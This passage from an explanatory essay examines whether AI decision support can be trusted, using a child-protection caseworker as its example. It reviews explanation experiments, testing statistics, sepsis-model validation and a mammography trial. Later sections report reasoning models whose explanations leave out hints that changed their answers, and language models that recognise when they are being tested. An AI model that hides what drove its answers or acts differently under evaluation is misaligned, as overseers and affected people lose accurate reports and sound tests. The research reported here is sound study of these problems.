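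The chart is easy to misread. Without the missed meals, the risk would drop by only 3 points, from 20% to 17%, but the caseworker might take the +9 to mean a drop of 9. A long bar shows that a fact strongly affects the software's score, not that it causes neglect. A fact that nobody recorded has no bar. If the chart has no bar for the grandmother, the software might have no information about her, or her move might have affected the score indirectly through a change in the housing record.

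### How a language model explains itself

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences. It produces text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If a caseworker asks for reasons after the model has recommended closing a case file, the explanation it then writes can't have affected the recommendation.

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in a long passage of text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Because the answer depends partly on this text, the text may be a better guide to how the model reached it than an explanation written afterwards. But the model can also respond to something in its input that the chain of thought doesn't mention.

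### What happened when people saw explanations

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI's answers came with explanations. But in most of them, the AI was much more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed the AI's advantage in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

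The study used three tasks and 1,626 participants recruited online. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words that LIME picked out or phrases that a researcher chose.

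People judging beer reviews without AI help were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either they or the AI did alone. When they also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence in any of the three tasks.

Two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall scores. Explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right, but made them do worse on beer reviews and law school questions when it was wrong. (This is the law school experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.) On book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on books, and may have learned from them to be careful.

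The law school explanations show how an AI can persuade people without being right. One of the researchers condensed the explanation of each correct answer from a test-preparation book, then wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and at about the same length. Participants therefore saw a plausible argument for whichever answer the AI recommended. A language model can now write such an argument for any option in seconds. If the caseworker's software recommends closing the file, it can add a sensible paragraph about stable housing and the lack of earlier reports, even if the child is unsafe.

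In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people examine explanations more carefully. Their 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

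Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing, because they are meant to make people think. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

| | No AI | Explanation straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
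| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think helped when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time when they were made to think and 56% when they were not. People also tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system more, so an office that chose software by staff preference could easily pick the wrong design.

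Every design with an AI included an explanation, so the experiment can't show how participants would have done with the AI's suggestion alone, or whether the explanations caused the harm.

### The average over many experiments

Haag's 2026 paper on explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles, measuring effects in standard deviations so that different experiments could be compared. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given AI advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If caseworkers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would mean about nine more correct decisions in every 1,000 files.

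Even this may be too generous. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor reporting of how the researchers assigned participants to groups, or from excluding participants afterwards. The riskier studies found larger benefits from adding explanations to AI advice:

| Risk of bias | Benefit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

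In the low-risk studies, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases, and −0.02 for what-if explanations, but these differences could be due to chance.

People's average accuracy across right and wrong advice can't show whether explanations help them catch more wrong outputs, because better decisions when the advice is right can offset worse decisions when it is wrong.

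In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for opposing effects of this kind. They gave 200 people an AI's advice on a price classification task, with or without a feature-based explanation. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer people switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, and both of these were associated with more such switching. The experiment varied only the explanations, so the links from trust and responsibility to behaviour are correlations. If they are causal, an explanation could make the caseworker feel less responsible for a decision that reporters would still blame on her.

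### When checking is cheap enough

Explanations have worked better in a maze task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people had to say which exit a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

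Showing the AI's path through the maze made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest ones, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking the answer against the effort of solving the maze themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. Following a highlighted line to see whether it hits a wall is quick, which saves a lot of effort in a large maze but hardly any in a small one that is easy to solve anyway.

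Two of their other experiments support this account. In one, the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), and people had to trace it onto the maze themselves. Over-reliance in medium mazes was no lower than with no explanation. In the other, people over-relied less when they could earn more for a right answer. The bonus should have made little difference if over-reliance were a fixed bias.

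For the caseworker, a check that catches every mistake is worth making if

time to check < chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake

If the software is wrong on 10% of files, a five-minute check is worth making whenever a mistake would be worse than losing 50 minutes of work. Wrongly closing a hungry child's case is worse than that. But the harm falls on the child, and the caseworker may not see it. If she weighs only the time she loses, she will check too little, and the office may have to set aside time for checking.

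Fok and Weld think explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this. In all five where it did, people and AI together beat both people alone and AI alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation was not clearly the cause.

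The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could already see the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five looks doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues, whose team included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what seems to be the same trivia experiment among those where the AI would have done better alone.

In the meals experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could have compared the list with the photograph and noticed, for example, that the rice was missing. Most still chose the wrong ingredient. They may not have known which foods were high in carbohydrates, or they may never have checked the list. An explanation that lets people check an output doesn't ensure that they will do so or know what to look for.

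What people already know may also explain a result that seems to contradict the maze experiments. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) includes an experiment in which feature-based explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, even in a maze they couldn't solve. But a chart showing that income counted heavily in the AI's output helps only people who already know how much income should count, and people often don't know that when the decision is hard.

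The caseworker can check some parts of an explanation this way, such as whether a housing record it quotes belongs to the right family. But she can't use it to verify that the child will be safe, because nobody knows that yet. A recommendation to close the file is also harder to check than one to visit, because a single alarming sentence in the nurse's report may justify a visit, while closing the file requires knowing that nothing important is missing from it. Fok and Weld point out the same asymmetry in the mazes, where a path that goes through a wall is invalid but doesn't prove that no other path exists.

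### Arguing against the recommendation

If explanations tend to persuade, software could sometimes show the caseworker reasons to doubt its recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with online participants answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, answering alone before seeing a simulated AI's answer and confidence. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

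Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason varied the AI's explanations according to how much people trusted it. When trust was below 5, the AI added reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers measured inappropriate reliance by adding the rate at which people rejected right advice to the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. Reasons for the answer cut this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task. Reasons against it cut the total by 19% to 36% when trust was high.

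The total is useful because, in the terms used for the office's test, it equals

(1 − a) + (1 − s)

A person who switches to the AI's answer at random gets a total of 100%, however often they switch. In a later experiment with a real language model, the total for people with very low or very high trust fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. This suggests they got better at telling right advice from wrong, and weren't only switching more or less often.

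Showing explanations all the time worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, participants who trusted it highly did worse with constant counterarguments than with no explanation. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so part of the benefit of counterarguments may come from slowing people down.

The caseworker's office would find this hard to copy. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, which the caseworker rarely does. The office would also need to estimate how much she trusts the software. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's previous interactions with the AI, but none of their methods reliably detected when it was high or low. High trust also isn't always a mistake. If the software is right on nearly all school reports, showing her arguments against its answer each time would waste her time and might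 lead her to abandon good decisions.

Software that picks its arguments according to how much the caseworker seems to trust it could also be used to manipulate her. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people that the system is estimating their trust. A simpler design would let the caseworker ask for the best case against any recommendation, though she might not think to ask when she trusts the software most.

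### Whether the explanation is true of the model

Fok and Weld argue that when someone is making a decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer. A path that leads through a maze to the exit is valid even if the AI guessed the exit first and drew the path afterwards.

This seems right when the caseworker can check the answer directly. But much of what she wants to learn from an explanation is about the software, such as whether it already took the grandmother's move into account. A false explanation could lead her to count the move twice or ignore it.

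An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes the model. Researchers often test the faithfulness of a language model's reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably changed its answer, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test on several models. When the professor's opinion changed the answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, its chain of thought described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a model built on the same base without the reasoning training. R1 described other hints less often. When a black square marked the suggested answer, as it had marked the right answers in earlier examples, R1 described its influence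 25% of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, hardly any model of either kind gave the question as a reason.

Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the difference. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct. Developers of older models often used a second model to score how much people would like the whole response, including the reasoning. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the scorer, it gave higher scores to responses that didn't mention the hint. This evidence is indirect because they couldn't use the developers' own scoring models, but it suggests that training a model to please readers could make its explanations more convincing and less true.

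Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. The kind of hint mattered too:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
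| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The hints that the models acknowledged least are also the ones most likely to appear in office work. The caseworker's file might contain last month's recommendation to close the case, or a note that a senior colleague sees no cause for concern. A model could follow that note but write an explanation that discusses only housing and school attendance.

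These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's main figures come from an AI judge that checked whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. Another method counted any matching phrase as an acknowledgment, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and used a panel of AI judges only when it found no match. This raised the figure for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The models usually mentioned the professor, but often without making clear that their answer depended on the professor's opinion. A caseworker reading quickly might not notice the difference.

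It also matters which text the caseworker sees. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the office's screen shows only the final answer and a short justification, the caseworker could miss a reason that appears only in the chain of thought.

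Hint tests cover only one kind of unfaithfulness, and the hints are artificial. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) also mentions Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not its internal workings. An explanation could pass every test and still be wrong about how the model works. But a failure is informative, because it shows that the hint changed the answer and the explanation left it out. Young also cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even if it isn't a complete account. For example, if a chain of thought confuses this family with another of the same surname, the caseworker has good reason to check the file.

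The office could run its own version of the test on copies of 200 old files. It would add a note to each copy saying that a supervisor favours closing the file, then count how often the recommendation changes and how often the explanation mentions the note. The office wouldn't need to know whether the families needed a visit. The test would also work on the bar chart, which should show a long bar for the note whenever the note changed the recommendation.

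### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for the reasons behind an output in the model's internal numbers. They can train a probe, a small formula that reads a single piece of information from those numbers. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Park and colleagues trained two probes on a model answering multiple-choice questions. One predicted the correct answer and the other predicted the answer the model would choose. When the two predictions differed, the model seemed to contain information pointing to the right answer that it wasn't using. Park and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal numbers while it was running, to make its choice match that information.

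A tool like this could help the caseworker more than a paragraph of reasons, because it could warn her that a recommendation may be wrong without having to persuade her of anything. It would help her much less in understanding why. A probe can find information about the housing record inside the model even if the record had no effect on the recommendation. To find out whether it had an effect, researchers have to change the model's internal numbers and see whether the recommendation changes. Even then, they would have tested only one of many possible reasons for the recommendation.

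Park and colleagues also trained their probes on questions with known answers. The office would need many old files for which it knew whether the child had needed a visit. Files that staff closed and never heard about again would be the hardest to label, and those are the files where a warning would have mattered most.

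## What testing and verification can establish

An office that can't find out why its software recommended closing a file can still test the software. But a test that supports one claim about the software may be irrelevant to another. Software that did well on 1,000 files in one county can do badly in another county, or in the same county after an update.

### Checking a single answer

People can check some answers without knowing how an AI system reached them. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) accompanied the proof and a version of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against fixed rules of logic. Nobody has to know how the models found the proof, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't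 follow. Mathematicians still have to check that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, but that takes much less work than checking the whole proof.

Most diagnoses and forecasts are hard to check. A biopsy can confirm that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, but it carries some risk, and doctors use AI software partly to decide who needs one. Forecasts are even harder to check. If the software gives a child a 20% risk of neglect and the child is then neglected, the forecast may still have been sound, because we would expect one in five children with that score to be neglected.

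Even when another method can check an output, using it every time may use up whatever the software was supposed to save. Doboszewski and Elder report that astronomers collect data on black holes faster than they can analyse it, so an image published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Machine learning appeals to astronomers because it is fast, but if they repeated every analysis by a slower method, they would still have the backlog. They could repeat only a sample, but that would estimate how often machine learning is right rather than check each result.

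### What a selection leaves out

Suppose an employer's software shortlists 50 of 1,000 applicants. A recruiter reads the 50 applications and finds that everyone on the shortlist is qualified. She still doesn't know how many of the 950 rejected applicants are also qualified. There could be none or several hundred, and the shortlist could look the same either way.

To find out, she has to read some of the rejected applications. Suppose she picks 100 of the 950 at random and none of those applicants is qualified. If 3% of the rejected applicants were qualified, the chance of picking 100 and missing all of the qualified ones would be about

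0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the software missed at most about 3% of the 950, or 28 people. (The 95% describes her method: a limit calculated this way will be too low no more than about one time in twenty.)

It is more useful to compare the 28 with the 50 people on the shortlist than with the 950 rejected. If the software missed 28 qualified people, it found only 50 out of 78, or 64%. To be equally confident that it had missed no more than five, the recruiter would have to read about 370 rejected applications and find no one qualified.

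She also has to choose the applications at random. If she reads only the 100 that came closest to making the shortlist, she won't find the good applicants the software ranked near the bottom. And she should mix in some shortlisted applications without marking them, because a reader who knows that the software rejected everyone in the pile may look for reasons to agree.

The child-protection office could sample the reports that a filter never shows the caseworker, as long as the office keeps them. Reading a discarded report may not show whether the child was safe, so the office would have to follow up with some of these families. Rejected job applications are easier to check, because a recruiter can often tell from the application whether someone has the required licence or degree.

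### How many tests an error rate needs

The recruiter's calculation works for any run of tests without a mistake. If a system gets each case wrong with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after such a run, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

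When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an office checks 1,000 of the software's files and finds no mistakes, it can rule out an error rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 files without a mistake, or about 47,000 if the software got one of them wrong.

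The caseworker's software made 100 mistakes in 1,000 files, so its error rate on files like those is probably between 8% and 12%, which is precise enough to be useful. The office knows far less about how the software does on school reports on newly arrived families. It got one of six wrong, so its true error rate on those could be anywhere from less than 1% to 64%.

The tests also have to be independent. If 30,000 files came from 3,000 families with ten reports each, software that misread one family's housing record might get all ten of that family's files wrong. The office would have much less evidence than it would from 30,000 independent files.

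For systems that can kill people when they fail, testing for the required reliability can take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would have to be tested for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

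Those calculations assume that testing happens at the speed of real use. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it faster than that would save little time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to process it, could meet the same standard after about 16 months of testing. The caseworker's software is more like this second program, since it could probably process 30,000 old files in an afternoon. But the office would also have to find out what happened to the 30,000 children to determine whether each answer was correct, and Butler and Finelli note that checking answers often takes much longer than running the program.

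Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less over time. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes tests of a military-style command and control system whose programmers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining faults are mostly those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

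A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. This problem seems worse for neural networks, because retraining one to correct a single kind of mistake can change many of its weights.

Another approach is to combine two systems so that each can catch the other's mistakes. If each is wrong 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 case in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming this independence for separately written programs. The caseworker was wrong on 15% of the office's 1,000 test files, and her software was wrong on 10%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 15 files, but they were both wrong on 30. Some files are probably hard for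 everybody, and a missing hospital record can mislead both a person and a program.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument. By then, faster computers had made enormous simulated tests practical. In tests that large, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the answer key is right, rather than whether there are enough cases. If the office's answer key were wrong about 1 file in 100, even perfect software would appear to make about 300 mistakes in 30,000 files, and testing more files would not lower that apparent error rate.

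Littlewood and Strigini also say that the limit to what tests can show depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, so no single number applies to every system. Most decision support also has to meet a much lower standard than one failure in a billion, because the people now doing the job make plenty of mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. An office can use a few thousand files to find out whether software makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers, but not to show that the software will never do something catastrophic.

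### The same system in another place

Suppose a program detects 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). How often its positive results are right depends on how common the disease is. For 1,000 patients:

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients it flags | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients it flags | 45 of 900 | about 50 of 990 |
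| Positive results that are right | 67% | 15% |

In general,

share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Even if the program worked equally well in both places, a specialist clinic could find it very useful while a GP's surgery found that most of its alarms were false. Often it won't work equally well, because the patients, equipment and record-keeping also differ. This is why researchers do external validation, testing a system on people, places or times other than those its developers used to build it.

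The best-known external validation of a medical AI system tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scored hospital patients for their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so random scoring would get 0.5.

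In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, an alarm might have helped only 183, whom the model caught and whose doctors hadn't given antibiotics in time.

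Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. This seems clearly right, because a hospital gains little from a warning that comes after its own doctor has responded. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

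Later studies found that performance also depended on the hospital. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), the AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one study, and averaged 0.65 across three studies. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Epic's model for predicting which patients will deteriorate, however, averaged 0.79 in outside tests, almost exactly what Epic had reported.

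Epic told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that most of these studies covered its first generation of models. Its second sepsis model came out in 2022, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old model in all four. The product thus became much better in the years after the criticism, perhaps because of it. As of August 2025, however, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

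The new model's results also show how much a hospital has to find out for itself. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to sound the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait for a score of 37. At these settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged actually developed sepsis. The health system with the highest AUROC, MetroHealth in Cleveland, did not have the most trustworthy alarms:

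| | MetroHealth | Oregon Health & Science University |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 96% | 88% |
| Patients with sepsis | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 20% | 26% |

Sepsis was so much rarer at MetroHealth that a better model produced a larger share of false alarms.

What researchers count also matters. The figures above treat each hospital visit as one case, but nurses see individual alerts, and one patient can set off many. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. A manager who had read only the AUROC might not foresee how quickly nurses would start ignoring the alerts.

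### Whether the test measured the right thing

A system can pass every accuracy test because its developers and testers chose the same wrong target. Many US health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore rated them as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

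The software could have predicted costs perfectly and still had this fault. Testing its cost predictions on ten times as many patients would only have made people more confident in it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of poorly controlled illness instead. Durán's "scientific practice" indicators should catch this sort of mistake, because a doctor could have pointed out that spending and sickness are different things.

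The caseworker's software might have a similar fault. If its developers trained it to predict whether anyone would report the family again, it may have partly learned which families have a nurse or a teacher watching them. A neglected toddler who never sees either could get a low score, and the test would count that score as correct if no report came.

Experts sometimes disagree on how to define the condition a model is meant to predict. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's second sepsis model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and scored it against three standard definitions of sepsis. The definitions counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, and the model's AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. The alarms were not most accurate under the definition with the highest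 AUROC, partly because that definition counted the fewest cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 to a hospital that uses the second definition, under which the model scored 0.85.

Using a system can also change the measure used to test it. The definition of sepsis in the four-system study depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alarm can prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm might help create a case that then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the rate of sepsis didn't change after the new model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Their AUROC of 0.89, under essentially the same definition, fell within the range from the four systems, so the effect was probably not large here. It could be larger in child protection,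 where a high score might lead to a visit that gives the office more to record.

### Whether anyone is better off

An accurate system may still do no good, because doctors may ignore it or already know what it tells them. To find out whether a system helps, researchers have to compare what happens to people with and without it, ideally by assigning them at random.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI support for breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists'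 reading work by 44%.

A screening programme can find more cancers without doing women any good, since some tumours would never have harmed them. So the trial's main measure was interval cancers, the ones that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

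| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial but stronger than the evidence supports for future patients. The rate of missed cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI arrangement "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did.

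The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Without AI, some of the other 65 or so might have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them earlier could have helped, and some might never have caused trouble. The number of interval cancers doesn't show how many were of each kind.

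Even on a cautious reading, this is strong evidence for using the system. Screening about as safely with 44% less reading work is a real benefit in a country short of radiologists. Nobody had to explain why the AI gave any particular scan its score. The trial tested the software and the radiologists together, as a hospital would use them. But a clinic where one radiologist normally reads each scan couldn't assume the same saving, because it would be replacing a different arrangement.

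Wong and colleagues did not design their four-system study to measure whether Epic's second sepsis model affects deaths or other outcomes, so the study provides no evidence of such effects. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model.

### After an update

All of these results describe a particular version of a system. Hatherley explains that developers can't simply leave a good version alone, because new cases become less like the old ones. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, so that the same facts arrive in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different illnesses. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, prompting patients who would once have stayed at home to come in for testing. Developers usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on newer data.

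Retraining can cause its own problems. A doctor who enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, might get different diagnoses. If two hospitals update their copies separately, a doctor who works at both might get different diagnoses on the same day. Hatherley calls the inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system *update opacity*. The newer diagnosis may also be worse, because adding training data can sometimes lower a model's accuracy, overall or for the group it serves worst.

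An update can even make the software more accurate and the office less so. Suppose the caseworker has learned that the old version is weak on anonymous phone calls. She checks its answers on all of those and catches half of its mistakes, but she accepts whatever it recommends on school reports. Over 1,000 files:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on phone calls | 80 | 30 |
| Mistakes on school reports | 20 | 50 |
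| Total mistakes by the software | 100 | 80 |
| Mistakes she doesn't catch | 60 | 65 |

A vendor could truthfully say that an update had raised a system's accuracy from 90% to 92%, even if its users then performed worse. Hatherley cites experiments in which updates sharply reduced the performance of people working with AI. Their performance recovered as they learned how the new version behaved, but patients treated in the meantime would have borne the risk.

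Hatherley considers several remedies, such as explanations that compare the old version's reasoning with the new one's, and updates designed to stay compatible with what users have learned. Each has limits; a compatible update, for example, may have to give up some accuracy to avoid surprising users.

A simpler precaution is to run the same old files through both versions and list the ones where the recommendation changed. The office doesn't need to know the right answers to do this. If 30 of 1,000 recommendations changed, a supervisor could read those 30 files and see whether they had anything in common, such as coming from schools. If none changed, the recommendation could still change in up to about 0.3% of similar files, by the rule of three. The office can only make this comparison if it knows the software has been updated, and a vendor that runs the software on its own computers can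 update it without telling anyone.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that a system treats test cases the same way it treats real ones. That assumption can be false. In 2015, Volkswagen was found to have programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Regulators could have repeated the test 30,000 times without learning how much the cars polluted on the road.

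Language models can learn to tell tests from real use without being programmed to, because their training text includes descriptions of AI tests and test questions often look artificial. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models were asked to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as tests or real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to make this distinction.

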